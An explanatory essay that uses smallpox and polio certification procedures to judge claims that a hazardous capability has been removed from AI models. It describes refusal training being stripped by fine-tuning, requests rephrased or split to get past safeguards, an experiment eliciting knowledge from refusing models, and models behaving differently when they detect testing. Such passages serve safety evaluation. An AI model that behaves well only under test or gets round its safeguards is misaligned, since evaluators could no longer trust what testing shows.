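# Certification standards for declaring a dangerous AI capability removed

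## What does it mean to declare a disease eradicated or a capability removed?

Disease certification is the procedure by which an independent body establishes that an infection has stopped spreading in a country, a region or the whole world. Smallpox is the standard example. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), accepted an expert commission's conclusion that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide, and governments could stop vaccinating. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make similar claims about their models, such as that a model has lost, or never acquired, the knowledge needed to help someone make a biological weapon. Such a statement is a removal claim, and the ability it concerns is a hazardous capability. No commission certifies removal claims. The question is which parts of the disease procedure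 apply to removal claims, and which depend on facts about viruses that have no counterpart in software.

### Control, elimination, eradication, extinction

Writers on public health have used "eradication" to mean at least four different things, from the end of transmission in one area to the extinction of the germ. The Dahlem Workshop, a scientific meeting held in March 1997, organized the terms, and Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* presents them as a series of levels.

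| Term | What has happened | Do control measures continue? | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases have fallen to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination | Infection has stopped within a defined area | Yes, to keep transmission from starting again | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | Infection has stopped worldwide, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

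Dowdle also has a separate category for eliminating a disease while its cause remains. For example, neonatal tetanus can disappear from a country where the bacterium that causes it is still common in the soil.

The terms were never fully agreed on. A year later, a group at a conference in Atlanta proposed replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication", according to proceedings published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That wording hides how fragile a regional result is. *How absolute is zero?*, a study of malaria terms, quotes a 1982 conference report that describes elimination as "reversible by importation of infection from other areas".

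Smallpox has been eradicated, but variola, the virus that causes it, is not extinct. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, yet two laboratories still keep live virus, CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping these stocks, on the advice of WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, and it plans to review the matter by 2029. Inspectors still visit both sites, and WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction at the American one in the spring of 2026. Other stocks may exist. In 2014 six forgotten vials from the 1950s turned up in a Maryland laboratory, and Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, notes that the possibility of further unknown samples is an argument for keeping the official ones.

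The 1980 declaration that smallpox had been eradicated covered only transmission between people. Some experts had urged that eradication should also require the destruction of every stock of the virus, but the people who certified it knew about the stocks in laboratory freezers and decided to exclude them. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and its Eradication*, describes ending transmission between people as "a practical and verifiable goal", and emptying the deep-freeze cabinets of every laboratory in every country as "impracticable and unenforceable". The declaration was possible to verify partly because it was limited to transmission.

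### What makes a disease eradicable

Dowdle names three main requirements. There must be an intervention that interrupts transmission. Diagnostic tools must be sensitive enough to detect any level of infection that could lead to transmission, and simple enough for laboratories everywhere to use. The agent must depend on humans, meaning it has no other vertebrate host and cannot multiply in the environment.

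Yellow fever did not meet the requirement about hosts. The Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Commission nominated it for global eradication in 1915, but the plan stopped making sense in the mid-1930s, when researchers realised that the virus also lived in animals. These animals were a reservoir, a place where an infection persists and from which it can return.

Smallpox came close to being an ideal candidate. Lederberg points out in *Summary and Assessment* that every infected person had a characteristic rash, so health workers could readily tell whether the virus was present in an area. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases, and the virus did not lie dormant in people who seemed well. The certifiers could therefore define eradication as the absence of visible illness. *The Certification of Eradication* adds that this criterion would not work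 for plague or tuberculosis. Polio is also harder to identify than smallpox, because other viruses cause a similar paralysis and telling them apart takes a specialised laboratory. Even a disease that meets the biological conditions can persist for decades. When fewer than 3,000 polio cases a year remained, Lederberg reported a plan to certify the world free of polio by 2005, but that target was missed.

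### How a language model holds knowledge

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network. Whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error slightly smaller. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can complete a sentence about the capital of Canada or the life cycle of a virus. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, but a developer cannot delete a fact from them like a row from a database, because no fact is stored in a separate place. True removal often means changing all the weights, according to *SoK*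 (2025), a survey of attempts to make models forget. Changing them all may damage the model's other abilities.

Fine-tuning continues the training process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. This can change the weights only slightly compared with pre-training, so a model may learn to refuse while the knowledge it would need to answer stays in the weights. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model can reverse the change.

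Who that is depends on who has access to the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on machines it controls, so it can add filters, watch for misuse and fix faults for every user at once. Anyone can download, copy and further train the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how open weights let poorer institutions study and adapt systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but also make safeguards easier for users to remove and leave the developer unable to recall the copies.

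### It refuses, it does not know, nobody can get it anywhere

A developer who announces that a model "cannot help" with a pathogen may mean that the model refuses, that it lacks the relevant knowledge, or that nobody can get this help from any model. People often confuse these claims, although each would need different evidence.

Training a model to refuse requests, or placing a filter in front of it, suppresses a capability without removing it. To prove that suppression works, a tester would have to show that no wording of a request gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that getting past safeguards has become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Some models also distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in testing may not carry over to deployment. The claim that suppression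 works is even harder to sustain once a model's weights are released. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) explains that a small fine-tuning run can strip refusal training from such a model because the underlying capability is still in the weights.

Saying that a model does not know something is a claim about its weights, but testers mostly see only its answers, which can mislead. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, trained two versions of an openly available model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse geography questions. Both versions refused all 159 test questions of the type "What is the capital of Canada?". The experimenters then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the refusing models, yes or no, whether each one was correct. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time,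 compared with 96.2% for the original model. The method was no use as an attack, because a majority vote among the small model's own suggestions did about as well across all 159 questions. But the result is strong evidence that the refusing models still held the facts.

A capability in a model trained to refuse is more like tuberculosis than smallpox. It normally shows no outward sign, just as tuberculosis can infect people without making them ill. Smallpox caused a visible rash, and infection without illness hardly mattered.

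Proud and Fram also write down what a developer would have to establish about an open-weight model. Leaving aside a term for the numerical precision of the stored weights, the condition is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

where θ is the set of edited weights, a is any attack that costs no more than a budget B (further training included), f is any format of question, and M is the model's score on the dangerous task. The score has to stay at or below the threshold τ in the worst combination of attack and format. A test tries some attacks and some formats. It can show that the maximum lies above the threshold; it cannot by itself show that the maximum lies below, because the attack that would have worked may be one that nobody tried.

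Researchers do not agree on what counts as removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose the strictest standard. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases where the model is (approximately) indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) applies much the same test to what it calls true forgetting, and describes this as an open challenge for large models. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a lower standard, under which a capability counts as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even though light fine-tuning may restore some of it. The same capability can thus be "erased" by one definition and only suppressed by another. The lower standard might be enough for a private model whose users can only type questions, but it is not enough for a model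 that anyone can download and retrain.

The stricter standard also has a problem when the target is a danger rather than a set of documents. Yoon and colleagues point out that an instruction to forget bomb-making leaves someone to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. Models may also combine harmless pieces of information for harmful ends, which Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, count among the main limits of the approach. If a developer retrained a model without any papers on weapons, but it could still answer questions about weapons by reasoning from general microbiology, it would pass the retraining test and remain dangerous. A removal claim therefore has to do more than list deleted files. It has to specify which capability is gone, at what level of help and against what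 kind of attacker.

Eradicating a capability would mean that nobody can get the help from any model, and no single developer is in a position to claim that. Thousands of open-weight variants with their guardrails removed are available for download, according to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*. Even if all of them lacked a given capability today, Proud and Fram note that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. Checking every copy on every private computer is the freezer problem again, but with files that can be duplicated at almost no cost. Removing a capability from one model is at best elimination, which holds only within a boundary and only until someone reintroduces the knowledge.

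### Why a false declaration costs more than a late one

Governments acted on the smallpox declaration by abolishing two expensive measures, routine vaccination and the vaccination requirement for international travellers. If the commission had waited another year, governments would have paid for both a little longer, and some people would have suffered side effects from a vaccine they did not need. Those burdens end once the declaration is made, whereas the harm from a wrong declaration grows over time, because children born after vaccination stops have no immunity and surveillance lapses. Dowdle writes that in eradication programmes "there is no room for failure", and Lederberg warns that the consequences of a return become graver every year.

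Polio shows the harm that withdrawing a vaccine too early can do. The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus, which occasionally regains the power to paralyse and spreads from person to person. Poliovirus comes in three types, and in September 2015 experts confirmed that wild type 2 was gone. In April 2016 countries switched to an oral vaccine without the type 2 component. According to WHO (2015), the date for the switch would be set once all persistent vaccine-derived type 2 virus had been absent for at least six months and a list of preparations was complete. Eight years later the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), which led the campaign, called the switch "an unqualified failure" in a draft evaluation. GPEI (2024) reported that vaccine-derived type 2 virus had infected or reinfected 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, and that the initiative had spent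 more than $1.8 billion on outbreaks.

The finding about the wild virus was correct, but the decision also depended on vaccine-derived virus remaining absent, and the evidence required for that was much weaker. Waiting would also have harmed people, because the old vaccine would have continued to cause occasional cases of paralysis. Acting too early and acting too late both do harm, and someone has to estimate how much worse one is than the other in each case.

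For AI models, the safeguards are filters, monitoring, refusal training and limits on access. These cost money and hinder legitimate biologists, so a developer who believes a capability is gone has good reason to relax them or publish the weights. Recognising a real removal too late means that some researchers face unnecessary refusals for a few months, but if a developer publishes the weights and the capability is still there, no later correction can reach the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make weapons. These developers assumed the capability was present until someone could show otherwise, whereas accepting a removal claim means assuming it is absent.

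## What proof was demanded before smallpox was declared eradicated?

A country that claimed to be free of smallpox had to assemble the evidence itself, and WHO then sent outside experts to check it. This division of work came from earlier campaigns. From 1954 the Pan American Health Organization had rules for listing a country as free of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever in cities, and in the 1960s WHO kept a similar register for malaria. *The Certification of Eradication* concludes from both that a visiting team cannot confirm on its own that something is absent from a whole country. A handful of experts will see only a tiny part of the population in a few weeks, so they have to rely on records that national staff compile and use their time in the field to check how reliable those records are.

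Much of the published account comes from the people who ran the procedure. Frank Fenner, the lead author of WHO's history of the campaign, also chaired the Global Commission that certified eradication. He and his co-authors acknowledge several mistakes, but they are describing their own work.

### A definition that surveillance could test

In 1962 WHO's Director-General proposed that a country could consider smallpox eradicated if it had no cases in the three years after a satisfactory vaccination programme ended. In 1967 a WHO scientific group dropped the link to vaccination and required only that transmission had stopped. In 1971 WHO's Expert Committee on Smallpox Eradication defined eradication as "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus". A country needed active surveillance and at least two years without a known case, apart from imported cases it had contained. Because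 smallpox crossed borders easily, the committee reserved the word "eradication" for whole continents.

The definition of eradication left out laboratory stocks. It could rely on visible illness because smallpox had no animal host and almost never spread without a rash. To survive, the virus had to reach a new person at least every three weeks. Wickett (1984), in *Smallpox*, calculates that even if each patient infected only one other person, there would be almost 20 cases a year, all of them visible. A real outbreak would have produced many more. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, puts the share of susceptible contacts who caught the disease at 40 to 90%.

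*The Certification of Eradication* adds that smallpox could not go undetected for long anywhere, because it would run out of people to infect in remote areas with few inhabitants and cause too many cases to overlook in towns. That argument was weaker for variola minor, a mild form that killed fewer than 5% of patients, compared with about 30% for the severe form, variola major. According to *The Completion of Global Certification*, variola minor could persist for many months among fairly small groups in Ethiopia's Ogaden desert, near where the world's last cases occurred.

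### What went into a country report

National health authorities presented their evidence in a country report, usually with help from WHO staff. They began with routine reporting, listing their hospitals and health posts and comparing the number of reports received with the number due, because a missing report did not show that a clinic had no smallpox. In Indonesia, only about 20% of the expected weekly reports arrived in 1972, rising to 50% by 1974, according to Smallpox and Its Eradication's *Certification by International Commissions*.

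WHO had good reason not to treat an absence of reported cases as proof that smallpox was gone. Iran reported no cases after 1963, but in 1971 a WHO consultant and staff of other health agencies passed on information that smallpox might be there. The disease had in fact returned. That year an American epidemiologist watching television news also recognised smallpox in film of a refugee camp in West Bengal. Neither the Indian government nor WHO had known of the outbreak.

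Countries sent out teams to look for smallpox cases. A search usually had to reach communities holding at least 20 to 25% of the population, with extra attention to border areas, places with poor health services and the sites of the last outbreaks. In the last countries to get rid of smallpox, teams went from house to house. In the autumn of 1976, more than 115,000 searchers in India covered 668,332 of the 674,491 villages on their list. Other staff then visited 107,409 villages and asked households whether a searcher had come, and 86% said yes. The searchers found 41,485 cases of chickenpox and none of smallpox.

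Those chickenpox cases were useful evidence because chickenpox was the disease people most often mistook for smallpox. A system that picked up a large share of chickenpox cases would very probably have picked up smallpox too. Pakistan paid its searchers one rupee for each chickenpox case they recorded in a national search in January 1976. India introduced rumour registers in 1974, in which health workers at first entered smallpox cases and later every case of fever with a rash. They entered 1,951,487 cases in 1976, and experienced supervisors examined all of them and found no smallpox.

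Laboratory tests settled doubtful cases. When smallpox was common, doctors could diagnose it by sight and sent few specimens, but as it became rare they sent many more. WHO's reference laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested 288 specimens in 1974 and more than 4,200 a year in 1978 and 1979. None contained variola virus after October 1977.

A long run of negative results can also come from a laboratory that can no longer detect the virus. Technicians tested for variola, the smallpox virus, by trying to grow it on a membrane from a chick embryo, where the chickenpox virus does not grow. An Indonesian laboratory could therefore test hundreds of chickenpox specimens correctly and never see anything grow. To check that the laboratories could still detect a virus that does grow there, staff occasionally submitted positive controls, which are samples known to contain what a test should find. These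 contained vaccinia, the live virus in smallpox vaccine, which grows on the membrane much as variola does. The laboratories found vaccinia in seven specimens in 1972 and 1973.

Officials also had reasons to hide cases. In parts of India, superiors took a report of smallpox as proof that the local health officer had vaccinated badly, and might transfer the officer as punishment. Some officials hid cases and quietly vaccinated the people nearby, hoping the outbreak would die down. While preparing for certification, India therefore required specimens from every outbreak of a blistering disease in which staff had taken containment measures, even by mistake.

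Indonesia had found similar concealment and began to offer money for reports of smallpox. The reward showed that the government wanted to hear about cases, and it gave junior staff a reason to go around a superior who suppressed reports. In 1978 WHO offered US$1,000 to the first person anywhere to report a confirmed case caught from another person. Many reports followed, some from France and the United States, but nobody collected the money.

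The rewards also helped measure how well the searchers were working. Assessors asked villagers whether they knew of the reward and how large it was. Because the amount changed from time to time, the answer showed roughly when news of the campaign had last reached the village. In India, 83% of the households questioned after the autumn search of 1976 knew of the reward. If smallpox had been spreading there, many of the people who saw it would have known they could be paid for reporting it.

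### Scars as evidence, and as a check on the searchers

Searches for sick people could only find smallpox that was present at the time, so certifiers also looked for facial scars to learn whether it had occurred in earlier years. About 70% of people who survived variola major in Asia had permanent pockmarks. Survey teams treated five or more depressed facial scars, each at least 2 millimetres across, as a sign of probable smallpox. They then asked when the person had been ill, which villagers usually remembered. If a scarred child had fallen ill after the last recorded case, the surveillance system had probably missed a case.

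Donald Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox unit, explained in a 1976 memorandum why surveys for smallpox scars suited western Africa, where intensive surveillance had ended years earlier. If the disease had persisted there, many people over a wide area would have caught it. Two-thirds would still have scars, and most of them would be children. Schools brought together children from many villages, so a team could examine them quickly.

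The teams examined children up to the age of 15, not only those born since the last known case. Some of the older children had been alive when smallpox was still common and should have had scars. If a team found no scars on any child, WHO had reason to doubt its work and could not conclude that the area was free of smallpox. The older children served as a positive control, because a team that found scars on them could be believed when it found none on the younger ones. An evaluator who finds no trace of a hazardous capability in an AI model needs a similar control, because a weak test can miss a capability that is present.

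Smallpox and Its Eradication gives the results of the main surveys:

| Survey | People examined | People with pockmarks | What the scars showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Africa, 1975–76 | 6.5 million | 8,390 | None in children under 6 |
| Central Africa, 1976–77 | 1.3 million | 1,566 | None in children aged 0–5 |
| Bangladesh, 1976 | 465,892 | 4,306 | Latest illness in 1975 |
| Burma, national teams, 1977 | 1.97 million | 0 | Nothing to date |
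| Burma, visiting commission, 1977 | 58,000 | 399 | Latest illness in 1968 |

In Bangladesh, the scars also showed the disease's decline. Survey teams found 417 people who had caught smallpox in 1972, 329 in 1973, 139 in 1974 and 54 in 1975. They found nobody who had caught it in 1976, though they did the survey in the second half of that year and could not have covered its last months. This matched the official records, which put the last known case in October 1975.

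Burma's national survey failed the visiting commission's check. The national teams had examined nearly two million children aged 5 to 14 and reported no pockmarks, but the commission found 399 scarred people among 58,000. Only 14 of the 399 were under 14, which explains part of the difference, but at that rate the national teams should still have found several hundred scarred children. Commissions tended to visit places where smallpox had been worst, so the national rate was probably lower, though hardly zero. *Smallpox and its Eradication* suggests that the national teams may have misunderstood what counted as a pockmark.

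The commission certified Burma anyway, because its own survey had found no infection later than 1968 and it was satisfied with the rest of the surveillance. The decision seems reasonable, but it relied on a sample about one thirty-fourth the size of the one that had failed. The older scars were the only grounds for questioning the two million negative results.

The pockmark surveys had other limits. In western Africa, teams left out small, remote villages because they assumed smallpox would have reached a larger place within a few years. Pockmarks were also little help where only variola minor had circulated; in Somalia, just 7% of patients had five or more facial scars a year after recovery. The surveys were therefore least useful in Brazil, Ethiopia and Somalia, which include the places where the world's last cases occurred.

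Ethiopia had to rely on chickenpox cases and laboratory specimens instead. Surveillance workers visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations between November 1978 and April 1979, and their supervisors investigated 7,260 cases of fever with a rash. Teams also returned to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 districts, where they found two outbreaks that the eradication programme had missed, both from before the last recorded case in August 1976. This was some evidence that the teams would have found newer outbreaks too. War and resettlement kept them from making the same visits in another 35 districts, mainly in Eritrea and the Ogaden.

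### Why two years, and why western Africa needed less paperwork

The two-year rule had little scientific basis at first. A scientific group adopted it in 1967 without much discussion, and *The Certification of Eradication* calls the choice "arbitrary". By 1971, the expert committee had observed that countries with reasonably effective surveillance found any remaining pockets of infection within 12 months of the apparent end of transmission, and it doubled that period to get two years.

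The two-year rule had a wide margin. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, and two years is about three times the longest of these delays. These were only the outbreaks that somebody had found, so in the early 1970s nobody could rule out a longer delay. The years without smallpox that followed are much better evidence against one. After smallpox had gone from the Indian subcontinent, WHO's smallpox unit thought one year would be enough in countries with active surveillance, but it kept to two to be safe.

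A long period without cases could also make up for weak surveillance. Western Africa recorded its last case in May 1970, and a commission did not certify its 15 countries until April 1976. American support for the campaign had ended in 1972, and by the time the commission arrived, many staff had moved to other jobs and records were scattered or lost. Between January 1972 and April 1976 the region, with about 122 million people, sent 75 specimens to Atlanta for testing, while Indonesia had tested more than 1,700 in three years.

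WHO asked these countries for the pockmark surveys and a simpler report based on a standard questionnaire. There was also evidence that their health services could notice an unusual disease. Between 1970 and 1976 they found eight human cases of monkeypox, which looks like smallpox, in remote parts of four countries. They had also noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and other rare, serious diseases. Local health staff learned of such outbreaks within six months and national officials within twelve.

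Monkeypox was an unplanned but imprecise positive control. Nobody knew how many monkeypox cases the health services had missed, so nobody could tell from the eight they found what share of smallpox cases they would have caught. But they did not need to catch a large share, because six years of continuous transmission would have produced at least many hundreds of smallpox cases, and one confirmed case would have been enough to stop certification. The health services could therefore have been good enough to detect transmission that had lasted six years, even if they would have missed a small, recent outbreak.

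### Who judged the evidence

WHO set up international commissions to examine the country reports because its own staff, like the governments, had an interest in success. The first commission provided little independent scrutiny. It visited South America in August 1973, two years after the continent's last case, which was in Brazil. The Brazilian government insisted that Alfredo Bica, its secretary of public health, chair the commission, and several members had worked in the eradication programme they were supposed to judge. WHO's smallpox unit had not given them a detailed plan, and they examined the records superficially.

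The commission concluded that transmission had stopped, then recommended that countries continue vaccinating much as before. *Smallpox and its Eradication* reads this advice as a sign that the members did not fully trust their own conclusion. The conclusion turned out to be right, but a commission led by an official of the country under examination would have struggled to persuade anyone who doubted it.

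WHO changed the procedure for Indonesia in 1974 by asking Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission, since these neighbours would be most at risk if smallpox was still present. Both nominees arrived with serious doubts. One had recently heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought the disease was almost certainly present in the slums of Jakarta. The smallpox unit welcomed their doubts because it thought other countries would find the commission's conclusion more convincing if the evidence convinced its sceptical members.

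Indonesia was still represented on the commission by Julie Sulianti Saroso, who directed disease control in its health ministry. She invited the other members to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". The chairman, the American paediatrician Paul Wehrle, was not quite neutral either. He had visited Indonesia the year before to look for weaknesses in surveillance, and had reported that he was personally convinced smallpox was gone. The commission certified the country after two weeks in the field.

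Later commissions followed the Indonesian example. WHO generally kept officials of the country under review off them, and members had the right to choose each day which villages and health posts to visit. They had to judge whether the surveillance system would have detected any smallpox present during the previous two years.

Politics sometimes made an independent visit impossible. In 1977 only Indian nationals could enter Bhutan, so the commission for India and Bhutan sent one member, an epidemiologist in the Indian armed forces. He went with R. N. Basu, who had led the Indian team that completed Bhutan's surveillance plan. The records were too weak to make up for this. Bhattacharya (2013), in *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, quotes two conflicting official accounts of Bhutan. One, from WHO's regional office, mentions a single importation between 1967 and 1975,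 while the other describes four outbreaks in those years and signs of more, found in 1976 surveys, that had gone unreported. The missed outbreaks were apparently small, and scattered villages and the custom of isolating patients had made it hard for smallpox to spread. But Bhutan's certificate depended more on geography and the evidence from India than on a thorough inspection.

A commission could either declare itself satisfied that smallpox had gone or state that it would be satisfied once the country had carried out specific measures and found no further cases. It could not simply reject the claim. A government given the second verdict knew exactly what was missing and could accept the verdict without admitting that its programme had failed. *The Certification of Eradication* dates these two options from the Indonesian commission, although the next chapter of the history describes the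 South American commission as already working under them.

The nine commissions that worked between 1973 and 1977 certified every country they visited. This record offers limited reassurance, because WHO's smallpox unit decided when a country was ready and often sent a future commission member ahead to point out gaps. Most of the testing took place before the formal visit. India first held its own national inspection, carried out by 32 members who knew they would be blamed for any deficiency they missed.

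By 1977 WHO also needed someone to decide what evidence would be enough worldwide, so it brought together 17 outside experts, most of whom then joined the Global Commission. They asked for more evidence where the risk was higher. Countries where smallpox had recently been endemic needed a full commission, while some other countries could have a visit from experts or submit a detailed report. These procedures covered 79 countries. The Global Commission accepted a signed statement from each of the rest that there had been no smallpox for at least two years.

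The Global Commission had some ties to the eradication campaign. The head of WHO's smallpox unit served as its secretary, and one member, P. N. Shrestha, had directed Nepal's eradication programme. Its strength was that many people with different interests had already examined the evidence, including 76 experts from 48 countries who had served on the international commissions. In December 1979, the Commission's members signed the finding that smallpox had been eradicated. Wickett reported in 1984 that WHO was still receiving about 20 reports of suspected smallpox a year, all of which had proved false.

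## How long must a disease be absent before its absence counts as proof?

Two years without a case was enough for smallpox because the virus could hardly spread without causing a rash. Most people who catch poliovirus, by contrast, have no symptoms but can still infect others, so the virus can move through a city for months or years while its hospitals see no polio. Epidemiologists call this silent circulation. To certify that polio has gone, they need to know how long the virus could circulate without a detected case, and how good the surveillance was during the period without cases.

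### How long polio can spread unseen

Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, put the share of infections that cause paralysis in people with no immunity at about 1 in 200 for type 1, the only wild type still circulating. The share is about 1 in 1,000 for type 3 and 1 in 2,000 for type 2. If type 1 infects 200 people with no immunity, the chance that it paralyses none of them is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance falls to 5% only after about 600 infections, and 600 infections with type 2 would still have a 74% chance of paralysing nobody. Wild type 3 virus reappeared in Sudan and Chad in 2004, after seven years (1997 to 2003) without a reported case.

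Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations to estimate how long certifiers should wait. Researchers can see every infection in a simulation, unlike in a real town, so they could calculate how often the virus was still spreading after two years in which nobody was paralysed. In a population of 200,000, that share could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years without a paralytic case to be 95% certain that the virus had gone, and after five years the chance that it had not was between 0.1% and 1%.

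Vaccination makes an absence of cases harder to interpret. It reduces the number of infections, so more time passes between cases of paralysis even when transmission continues. A country that has almost stopped the virus can therefore look much like one that has stopped it completely.

The three-year figure depends on simplifying assumptions. Everyone in the simulated population mixed with everyone else. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* that Eichner and Dietz also assumed doctors would report every paralysed patient, and left out sewage tests for the virus. Missed patients would lengthen the necessary wait, and sewage tests could shorten it. Later models of particular places, which Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues review, gave waits of six months to three years, even with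 perfect reporting of paralysis.

Isolated communities can make the wait longer still. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a population of one million in which a tenth of the people were under-vaccinated. They assumed that surveillance detected 95% of paralysed patients in the rest of the population, and varied the share detected in the under-vaccinated group. If the group mixed fairly freely with everyone else, poor surveillance within it made little difference, because the infection also paralysed people outside the group, whose doctors would report it. If the group was completely isolated and surveillance detected only a tenth of its paralysed patients, it took almost six years without a detection to reach 95% confidence that the infection was gone.

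In the same model, the virus could not persist for more than five years in an isolated, unvaccinated population of 4,000 or fewer, and it had an even chance of lasting that long only in populations of at least 20,000. The greatest danger comes from communities that are large enough to sustain the virus but have little contact with the people whom surveillance covers well.

### What the surveillance targets measure

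Polio programmes look for the virus in patients and in sewage. Health workers should report every child under 15 who develops acute flaccid paralysis, meaning sudden weakness or paralysis of the limbs, whatever they think caused it. A laboratory then tests the child's stool for poliovirus. Programmes also collect wastewater from treatment plants, open drains and streams. Sewage can reveal infections in people who feel well, but only if their waste reaches a collection site.

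Nightingale and colleagues describe three targets by which WHO and GPEI, which leads the polio campaign, judge this work:

- Countries where polio is endemic should report at least 2 cases of AFP from causes other than polio for every 100,000 children under 15 each year.
- At least 85% of the patients should have adequate stool samples. This means two samples taken more than 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of paralysis, that reach the laboratory in good condition.
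- At least half of the sewage samples should contain enteroviruses, the group of common gut viruses to which poliovirus belongs.

The first and third targets check that surveillance is working, as did the chickenpox cases that Indian searchers recorded during the smallpox campaign. Children everywhere become paralysed for reasons other than polio, so a district that reports no paralysis is probably not looking for it. Enteroviruses are common in sewage, so a site that never yields one would probably miss poliovirus too.

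A country can meet all three targets and still have little chance of finding the virus. Surveillance sensitivity is the probability that the system would detect infection if it were present at a stated level. Even perfect reporting of paralysis reveals only about one type 1 infection in 200. Earlier studies that tried to measure this probability, rather than just check whether targets were met, estimated it at 1 to 30% for paralysis surveillance and 30 to 55% for sewage sampling. Their methods and definitions differed so much that the numbers are hard to compare.

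The targets also mainly measure surveillance among the people it already reaches. In Nigeria between 2014 and 2016, most districts reported paralysis at no less than ten times the target rate, but on average only about 3% of a district's population lived within 5 kilometres of an active sewage-sampling site. A district's overall rate can also be high because its towns report many patients, even if villages cut off by fighting report none.

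### From one infection to the probability of freedom

Researchers in animal health developed a way to turn surveillance records into a probability that a disease is absent. Nightingale and colleagues applied it to polio. They start with one infected child and multiply the chances of each step that must happen before anyone detects the virus. For paralysis surveillance, the infection must cause paralysis, a health worker must report the patient, someone must collect adequate stool samples, and the laboratory must find the virus. With plausible values for a district that just meets the stool target, the calculation is

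$$P = 0.005 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.97 \approx 0.0037$$

Surveillance would therefore detect about one infection in 270. Most of the others would be missed at the first step, which better clinics or laboratories cannot change.

The next step is to scale this up to a district. That requires a design prevalence, which is the level of infection that surveillance must be able to detect. Suppose the district has 150,000 children under 15 and the certifier chooses a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000, or about 15 infected children. The chance of detecting at least one of them in a month is

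$$Se = 1 - (1 - D \times P)^N = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.0037}{10{,}000}\right)^{150{,}000} \approx 0.054$$

where D is the design prevalence, N is the number of children and Se is the monthly sensitivity. The system has a 5.4% chance of finding the virus in any given month.

Bayes' theorem then shows how much a month without a detection should raise the certifier's confidence that the district is free of the disease. If there were 1,000 districts like this one, half infected and half free, all 500 free districts would report no detections, because laboratories recheck positive results and the method assumes that no false positives remain. About 473 of the 500 infected districts would also report none. Of these 973 districts, 500 are free, so one negative month raises the probability of freedom only from 50% to 51.4%.

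The certifier repeats the calculation each month, starting from the previous month's answer. After n negative months, starting from even odds, the probability of freedom is

$$F_n = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - Se)^n}$$

This is the probability that infection is below the design prevalence. It does not mean that there is no virus at all, so the choice of design prevalence matters a great deal:

| Months without a detection | Probability of freedom, design prevalence 1 in 10,000 | Probability of freedom, design prevalence 1 in 100,000 |
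|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 66% | 52% |
| 24 | 79% | 53% |
| 36 | 88% | 55% |
| 60 | 97% | 58% |

With the same surveillance, it takes 53 months to reach 95% confidence that fewer than 1 child in 10,000 is infected, but about 44 years to reach the same confidence for 1 in 100,000. A certifier's claim of 95% confidence is therefore incomplete unless it includes the design prevalence, the infection rate being ruled out.

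Nobody has firm evidence for the lowest level of infection at which polio can keep spreading. Nightingale and colleagues reasoned that this threshold had to be well below 1 in 2,000. For their main results they used a cautious 1 in 100,000, because a premature declaration would do so much harm, and they tried 1 in 10,000 only to see how much the answer would change.

The virus can also return from abroad during the wait. The researchers therefore added a small monthly chance of reintroduction, centred on 1 in 1,000, before counting each new negative result. In the worked district with a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this lowers the probability of freedom after 36 months from 88% to 87%. The more important effect is that confidence can no longer approach 100%. If r is the monthly chance of reintroduction, the probability of freedom levels off at

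$$F_{\max} = \frac{Se - r}{Se\,(1 - r)}$$

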